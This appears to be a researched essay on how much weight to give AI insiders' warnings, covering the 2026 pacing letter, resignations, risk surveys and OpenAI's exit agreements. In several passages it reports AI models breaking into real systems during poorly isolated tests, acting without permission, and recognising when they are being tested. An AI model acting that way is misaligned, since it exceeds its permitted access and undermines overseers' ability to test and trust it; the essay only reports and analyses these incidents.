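Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. ChatGPT was then about five months old, and Hinton could point to few actual incidents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10% to 20%.

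By the summer of 2026, people who still ran the companies' research were issuing similar warnings jointly. On 28 July, about a week after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

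The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development, usually by agreement. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A count that evening found 350 from OpenAI, about 3.3% of its workforce, compared with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google's AI operation. Those percentages use LinkedIn headcounts for whole workforces, so they probably understate support among researchers. The total later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

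The signatories' seniority was more unusual than their number. They included Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. thezvi noted the absence of xAI staff.

So many people could sign the statement because it left a lot open. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, thought developers had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or the end of humanity.

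Marks later wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Many signatories may want this, but the letter's wording is weaker, and at least one OpenAI signatory said he was not in favour of stopping. The signatures are good evidence that insiders want the option of a slowdown, but give little indication of how many would use it now.

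Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, pointed to antitrust law as a practical reason for involving the government. It generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product, so companies that wanted to slow down together might need official permission.

### The Cambridge paper

A University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy published the paper by Chan and colleagues on 28 September 2026. The 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, Song of Meta and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported that the company scientists signed in their own names, not on behalf of their employers.

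They asked for more than the July signatories had. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide spending between people and computing power. They also want governments to consider tests by independent bodies before a company uses a new system internally, limits on how much systems' abilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They recognise that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

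Pachocki and Clark help lead companies that are trying to automate AI research, so their support for outside limits on it is hard to dismiss as ignorance or rivalry. Their support does not make the forecast of an explosion more precise. Much of the data that would settle the question exists only inside the companies, and the authors describe current voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. Pachocki and Clark are well placed to help provide the missing data, at least for their own companies.

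### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety (quoted in Queally, 2026). He found its safety efforts earnest, but came to believe that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks. He said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

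In the post announcing his departure, Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." In the posts that followed, he said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are caught in a race to get there first because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. He called this race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be launching from its internal chat system.

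Coxon also said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers make their public statements sound sensible but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, though several colleagues soon said similar things in public.

Coxon was optimistic about coordination. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable, but that preventing a global race might take more drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. In July he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which requested only the tools for slowing development. Six weeks later he urged researchers to ask themselves whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He wrote that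 they could keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

In an interview the next day, he narrowed his accusation. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

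A reader of only his first post could reasonably have thought that he had witnessed misconduct at Anthropic. His statements are consistent if "acting responsibly" requires a company to stay out of the race, as most of his posts argue. His charge against Anthropic is then a judgement about its strategy, which an investigator could not confirm by finding a skipped test or a falsified report.

Coxon told Axios that he finally left because of the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said that models that recognise a test and think about it had once been science fiction and were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

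Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since a public backlash against data centres had already made people suspicious of the industry. Lichtenberg also cautions that the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

### The colleagues who stayed

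Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the following day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that no such plan was clearly on track. In a follow-up quoted by Queally, he said he considered the risk from present models low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

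Hubinger's estimate is a forecast about systems that don't yet exist, but his statement about the missing plan describes work he leads. Outsiders can learn more from that statement than from Coxon, who trained models but did not run the research on controlling them.

Marks, writing in a personal capacity, called Coxon's posts "very worth reading". He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, the fear is less likely to come mainly from junior staff who know little about the companies' plans. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and later left the company. Josh Engels, who had signed the July statement, also left Google DeepMind.

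### Stay or leave?

On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. Ten days earlier he had published the Cambridge paper with Pachocki and Clark, who had both stayed in senior jobs at such companies.

Coxon and Marks describe the race in nearly the same terms but made different choices. Marks works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction-level outcomes less likely. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable. If a researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses some speed, at least until it hires a replacement, whereas losing someone like Marks may just leave fewer people looking for problems while the company goes as fast as before. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for people who build models than for people who study how to control them.

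That distinction is harder to apply to safety staff than it looks. Their work can make a model easier to sell, and their presence can reassure the public that the company has the problem under control. They may also have less influence than they hope. Leike led a team at OpenAI that struggled to get its promised computing power, and Robinson found that constant launches left him hardly any time to press for larger changes.

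Staff who stay do have some influence. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it. Hubinger's admission about superintelligence also carried weight because he still led the work. If staff left en masse, fewer people could make such statements from current knowledge. But if they stay and their warnings change nothing, the companies keep their labour and also gain a reputation for candour.

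Neither side can point to a clear test. Leike's departure did not visibly slow OpenAI, but he was one person and he went to a competitor. A case closer to what Bengio recommended would be most of a frontier developer's safety researchers leaving at once to work outside the industry, and that has not happened yet.

### The companies' answers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Coxon's resignation, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But both had already accepted much of the race argument. In June 2026, Sam Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation to enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. When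 OpenAI endorsed the July letter, it said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, but it did not commit to any immediate action.

Their conduct over the summer was mixed. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Yet Nolan reported that OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model. Later that month, according to RMF24, it halted training of its newest model after learning of further intrusions. A developer evidently can stop for a while without dropping out of the race. But these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the race argument concerns whether a company will hold back before anything does.

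In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

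The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. It estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect was so small because Anthropic's rivals did not stop and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

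Anthropic may still benefit from the extra weeks if it uses them to fix weaknesses in its security. The 14-day wait is a more direct attempt to slow the feedback loop, because it delays the use of a new model to help build the next one. The wait would change the pace of the whole industry only if other developers adopted it too, and each would want to know that the others were keeping to it. Outsiders can't easily see when a company starts using a model internally, so an agreement to wait would depend on the kind of verification tools that the July signatories asked the US government to help develop.

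## How much weight should the warnings carry?

Warnings about AI mix claims that deserve very different amounts of trust. Some insiders report an event at work, such as a launch without approval. Some judge whether a practice is good enough. Others forecast what AI will do, often based on systems that nobody has built yet. A single post may contain all three kinds of claim, and a reader who believes the report can easily extend the same trust to the forecast. Working at a frontier developer makes someone a good witness to events there, a less reliable judge of its practices, and only a slightly better forecaster than a well-informed outsider.

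### What a job lets someone know

An engineer who sees a model fail a test, or sits in the meeting where managers approve the launch anyway, knows something that outsiders don't. The engineer may still misremember, repeat what a colleague said, or never hear that another team fixed the fault a day later. But someone with access to the company can check the account against emails, logs and other witnesses.

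Judging whether a safety practice is adequate requires a standard as well as the facts. Suppose a company tests a model for ten days before releasing it. Whether ten days is enough depends on how long dangerous abilities take to find, how much harm an undetected one could do, and what the other safeguards would catch. The person who ran the tests may know little about some of these. Employees also see only part of the company. A safety researcher knows which requests for computing power managers refused, but not always what they used it for instead. If David Robinson is right that OpenAI hired hardly anyone from aviation or nuclear safety, its staff lacked some of the experience they needed to judge its precautions.

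Insiders use models months before the public does and see how fast each generation improves, which gives them some advantage in predicting what the next generation will do. But they have much the same arguments as everyone else about whether a far more capable system would kill people. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also said that researchers often do not expect the results of large-scale training, according to 444's *Lemondott az Anthropic egyik kutatója, szerinte felelőtlenül folyik a mesterségesintelligencia-fejlesztés* (2026). He meant this as a reason for caution, and it is one, but it is also a reason not to assume that people who work closely with the models can foresee the results.

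The science writer Philip Ball makes a related complaint in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says commentators believed what AI builders said about extinction because they assumed the builders must know best, while the media ignored critics or treated them as token sceptics. He is right about the extinction forecasts, but his objection is much weaker when an employee says that a particular test did not happen.

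### Five dated claims

The claims below come from named insiders, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

| Insider and date | Claim | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | His team had struggled to get computing power | Event | Supported by other people familiar with the team; OpenAI has published no figures |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Microsoft tried out an early GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Event | Borne out |
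| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | No frontier developer is ready for AGI | Judgement | Later incidents fit it, but nobody has agreed what "ready" means |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Forecast | Not borne out on time |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Control could slip away by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Undecided |

Kokotajlo's claim is the best supported of the five because Microsoft confirmed it. Brundage's claim is harder to settle. A company ready for AGI would presumably have prevented its agents' break-ins in 2026, but Brundage was talking about AGI itself, which OpenAI could say it was still preparing for.

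Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The deadline passed in September 2025, and the following month he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic. But he had been talking about code in general, and Anthropic uses AI unusually heavily. Even there, the reported share of approved code written by AI was only "more than 80%" in May 2026. He was right about the direction but too early on the date, despite knowing as much about AI coding as almost anyone. Warnings about self-improving AI depend on this kind of timing, although his forecast was not itself a warning of catastrophe.

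According to 444, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios the process could get out of control by the end of 2027. Nobody can check that before 2028, and even if it hasn't happened by then, he won't have been proved wrong, because he said only that it could. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is also hard to check. Even if the true figure were just over 10%, there would be almost a 90% chance that people would be alive in 2036 and think he had been wrong. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That warning has neither a percentage nor a date, so readers will never be able to check whether it was right.

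Forecasts that do give dates can change a lot when one input changes. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well AI systems choose and run experiments, and the best model tested beat the human experts. When the researchers put this result into a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive and warned that their tasks were deliberately easy to check, unlike much real research.

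These five claims illustrate why a listener should ask what would count against a claim before deciding how far to trust the person making it. They are too few to establish a success rate, and they were hand-picked.

### Employees and fraud

Economists have studied insiders in finance for longer than insiders in AI. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, 7%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed about 41%.

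Employees therefore caught more frauds than the professionals whose job was to look for them, but they still missed or kept quiet about most frauds. Journalists, industry regulators and others found the rest. The study could include only frauds that somebody eventually discovered.

NAVEX, which runs internal hotlines for companies, has found in recent years that its customers substantiate somewhat more than two in five of the reports they investigate. Many of those reports concern personnel disputes, and the companies are judging complaints about themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often staff warnings are correct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. A large number of complaints may mean that staff trust the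 system enough to use it. OpenAI's long list of public critics is likewise poor evidence that it is less safe than a company whose staff say nothing.

Some of this applies to AI, since employees at frontier developers have the same advantage of access, and incentives probably affect whether they come forward. But fraud has a legal definition, and investigators can usually check a report against the company's accounts. No similar records can settle whether ten days of testing is enough, still less whether superintelligence will kill everyone. The finance research is a reason to take Kokotajlo's claim about India seriously, but it has no bearing on Hubinger's 10% estimate.

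### Do the critics speak for anyone else?

People who warn the public are not a random sample of staff. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much self-selection can matter. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording, answer format and date explain some of that gap, but it may also reflect who chose to attend.

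The staff who speak publicly may not be representative, so the public record could overstate or understate concern at AI companies. The most alarmed people may be the most likely to post, while others who are just as worried may keep quiet for fear of harming their careers. Most staff stay in their jobs, which sceptics can read as a sign that they disagree with those who leave. But staying does not mean someone is unconcerned, since Hubinger and Samuel Marks both backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Marks also said that senior staff tend to be more worried, though this was an impression rather than a count.

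A survey is a better way to correct for who chooses to speak out, because it can include people who haven't. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the group invited 19,874 people and analysed replies from 1,580. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%.

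Hubinger's figure is therefore less unusual than it sounds, although his claim was bolder because he was estimating the chance of extinction alone, within ten years, whereas the survey question included disempowerment and set no deadline. The researchers also disagreed with each other. A quarter put the chance at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher, which led Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, to conclude that the field has no consensus for outsiders to rely on.

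The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Staff at frontier developers were probably under-represented because their companies now publish less. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not see a 50% chance of every occupation being automated until 2098. Since such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, many respondents probably have no settled forecast, and their percentages for extinction also deserve caution.

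Critics have also objected to the extinction question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing in the survey's 2023 edition promoted the idea it was meant to measure. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied that people underrated the method because of misunderstandings, and conceded that an earlier write-up may have explained it too briefly.

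Other surveys also find much concern, but often about different things. In an open-ended study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about false information. In that survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

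*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk over the next five years. They saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of these risks if current trends continued. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts answered in several rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. IDM contrasts their estimates with an earlier forecasting tournament, which put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. Extinction is a much higher threshold than the study's definition of catastrophe.

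The most recent and smallest poll, by the technology news site Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

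*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

These surveys show that the fear is not limited to a few vocal insiders, but they cannot show that it is accurate. They also give little support to any single remedy. In 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

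### Marketing and other motives

Some critics think talk of doom is advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reported suspicions that the alarm would boost Anthropic before its share offering, help companies regulate themselves or hold back Chinese competitors.

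These motives are plausible for executives with shares to sell, though a claim that helps sell a product can still be true. The motives explain some warnings better than others. A warning that a model may be too powerful could impress an investor, but it is hard to see what a company gains when a former employee reports that it skipped a safety check. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that "no public relations team would have signed off on" Hubinger's post endorsing Coxon.

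In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) lists failed predictions by Bill Gates on the end of spam, Mark Zuckerberg on the metaverse, and Elon Musk on a Mars landing. Most were promises about products, and none was a safety warning from staff. They are a good reason to distrust the dates executives predict. Jones also says that loss of control has not happened, which is true in the most important sense. But by the time he wrote, in October 2026, agents had already acted outside their developers' control for a time.

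Critics may also be influenced by rival employers, funders or grudges. Leike criticised OpenAI and then joined Anthropic, which gains if customers think OpenAI is careless. Josh Engels and Joe Benton left Google DeepMind and Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and becomes more important if people fear those models. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026) reports that Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20% and that he turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so his new job probably reflects his views more than it caused them. Someone who lost an argument inside a company may also give an unfair account of it later.

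A speaker's motives matter most when their word is the only evidence. Kokotajlo's account of the India test doesn't rest on his word alone, so readers can believe it without knowing what he thought of OpenAI. We have only Coxon's word that executives express fear in private, so his motives are worth examining.

### What giving up money proves

Economists call an act a costly signal when a liar would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose a researcher who resigns to give a warning loses shares worth $500,000 and can expect attention and job offers worth $100,000. Someone who didn't believe the warning would stay, so a researcher who resigns probably means it. If the attention and job offers were worth $1 million, the resignation would be much weaker evidence of sincerity.

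Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Leaving before the shares vested is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their shares, so their departures cost them less.

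The evidence is imperfect, partly because Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. He could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, as the marketing theory implies, and lose if it leads to strict regulation. How long he worked at Anthropic is also disputed. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, cites a report that he spent about six weeks there, or at most a few months. A shorter stay would have left him further from vesting, making his sacrifice less striking, and given him less time to see how the company works.

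Coxon's sacrifice tells us little about whether he is right, since plenty of people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false. Sincerity helps a little, because we can learn something from the honest opinion of someone who knows the subject, but it cannot make that opinion more reliable than the person's knowledge allows. Coxon trained models, so his descriptions of how they behave in tests deserve more trust than his forecasts of what superintelligence would do.

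### Huang and Trump

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the warnings but distinguished whistleblowing from forecasting. "Whistleblowing is fine," he said at a conference on 14 September 2026, but he called predictions "less fine" because, in his view, they were not grounded in science (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). He also praised Coxon's "great courage" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

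Days later Huang made his own forecast, saying there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He is right that nobody has a scientific method for reaching 10%, but nobody has one for reaching zero either. Huang has also suggested that AI leaders who call for a slowdown have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The same suspicion applies to him, since demand for AI chips has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, at $5.3 trillion. When CBS News raised this, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely. That gives Nvidia a reason to want to prevent accidents that would hurt sales, but a company can still profit for years from a risk that has not yet caused a disaster.

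Donald Trump telephoned Huang on stage at the September conference and called the whole thing "a hoax". He said the people raising fears were playing into the hands of political opponents and China. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet he also told Huang that "we have to be a little bit careful", Raj reported. Trump gave no technical reason for dismissing the danger. "Hoax" also poorly describes break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves admitted, even though doing so somewhat damaged their reputations.

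Huang's practical argument is better than his forecast. He told CBS News that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry already cover harmful AI, and that governments should apply those before writing new ones. Such laws could make a developer pay for a break-in and give it a reason to prevent the next one, but they would do little about a catastrophe so severe that no lawsuit could follow. Huang also said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware, but someone would first have to find out whether the experiments had become unsafe.

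### A familiar kind of failure?

Security specialists offer a more useful objection. They take the incidents seriously but see them as a faster version of an old problem. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents," Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall. He thinks that if agents are touching systems they should not touch, better security may be the more attainable first step. He would not predict the future and readily accepted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

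Other specialists doubt that the old methods will be enough. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, said that thousands of agents working together could eventually get past the defenses. Defenders developed their practices against human attackers, who can't work around the clock.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents has moved towards the insiders' view. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It described these as more operational failures than alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' behavior, saying that biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to exploit the faulty test setups.

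Both explanations can be right, because staff made a mistake that gave the models an opportunity, and the models took it. Tighter isolation would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not stop a future model from behaving recklessly wherever it had legitimate access. Hubinger is worried about that recklessness, and the specialists do not claim to have solved it. But a government could require developers to isolate their tests properly without first deciding whether his 10% estimate is right.

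## What keeps staff from speaking in public?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The promise was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. OpenAI has since dropped the promise from its standard paperwork, but other contracts still discourage staff from speaking, and some of the pressure to keep quiet doesn't come from contracts.

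### What the contracts say

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids people from revealing confidential information they learned through their work. Staff usually sign one when they join. It covers facts, such as how a company trains its models, but people can still give opinions that don't reveal those facts. In a 2024 discussion started by simeon_c on the online forum LessWrong, contributors disagreed about how much harm these agreements do. One had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them reasonable. Another had met many people who were so unsure what their agreements allowed that they said almost nothing about the company.

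A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Someone who has signed one could praise the company's published safety report but not point out its mistakes. According to a Vox report that Futurism quotes, OpenAI's agreement lasted for life, and even admitting that it existed would violate it.

A release of claims is a promise not to sue a former employer. Companies often offer extra severance pay in return, and a departing employee can turn down the offer without losing anything they already own. OpenAI attached its non-disparagement terms to the release and offered nothing extra. Vox found that people who signed got only the right to keep their vested equity, which they had already earned by working there long enough.

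OpenAI's documents also let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days. If it dismissed someone, it could reduce their holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could choose who took part in tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Anyone shut out would still own their shares but might wait years for another chance to sell.

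These terms reinforced one another. People signed the release, which banned criticism, because their equity was under threat, and the secrecy clause stopped them from warning colleagues about it. In two cases that Vox reviewed, people had only seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, people who signed also became personally liable, without limit, for any later harm they did to the company's finances or reputation.

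Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Some LessWrong contributors doubted that a court would allow it. But a threat can work even if it would probably fail in court. If someone holds $2 million of equity and a lawyer gives them an 80% chance of keeping it, refusing to sign would cost them $400,000 on average, before legal fees. In return, they would gain only the freedom to criticise a former employer.

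### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo faced this decision when he left OpenAI in 2024, after two years there. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated on LessWrong that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was about $350,000. Both are rough, since shares in a private company have no market price, and Kokotajlo said he was unsure how to value his.

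He refused to sign, so he took on no new obligations when he left, though the confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him. He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", although he didn't yet know what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders should repay some of his loss, to encourage others to refuse. Another contributor thought the money would do more good paying for a legal challenge, because a court victory could free every former employee at once.

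Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI abandoned them within a week. The company said it had never taken back vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. Kokotajlo therefore seems not to have lost the roughly $2 million he risked, though he could not have known he would keep it when he refused to sign.

### OpenAI's explanation

Sam Altman apologised the day after the first Vox report, saying he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in any document. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

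Vox then obtained documents that made this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and those papers contained the powers to cancel shares and block sales. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got there without Altman's knowledge.

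The published signatures show that Altman had the chance to find out a year earlier, but they don't prove that he knew, because executives sign many long documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the signatures can't settle whether he was right.

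Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity also left out the company's threat to exclude a former employee from future tender offers. OpenAI had first threatened to cancel his shares, but switched to this threat after he hired a lawyer and refused to sign. It could have carried out the second threat without making Altman's statement false.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to CNBC. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It also removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

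OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics sell.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the agreements. SEC rules forbid companies to use NDAs to discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their federal right to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). On 1 July they wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler, asking the agency to immediately investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements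 and review the company's efforts to fix them.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had permitted each disclosure. If staff had to ask permission, OpenAI would learn who was making a disclosure before the government received it.

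The result of the complaint is not publicly known. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that the SEC had responded, according to Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC often investigates in private, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that it dismissed the complaint. Even a ruling against OpenAI would have done little for public critics, because the rules cited in the complaint protect people who go to a regulator.

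### A right to warn

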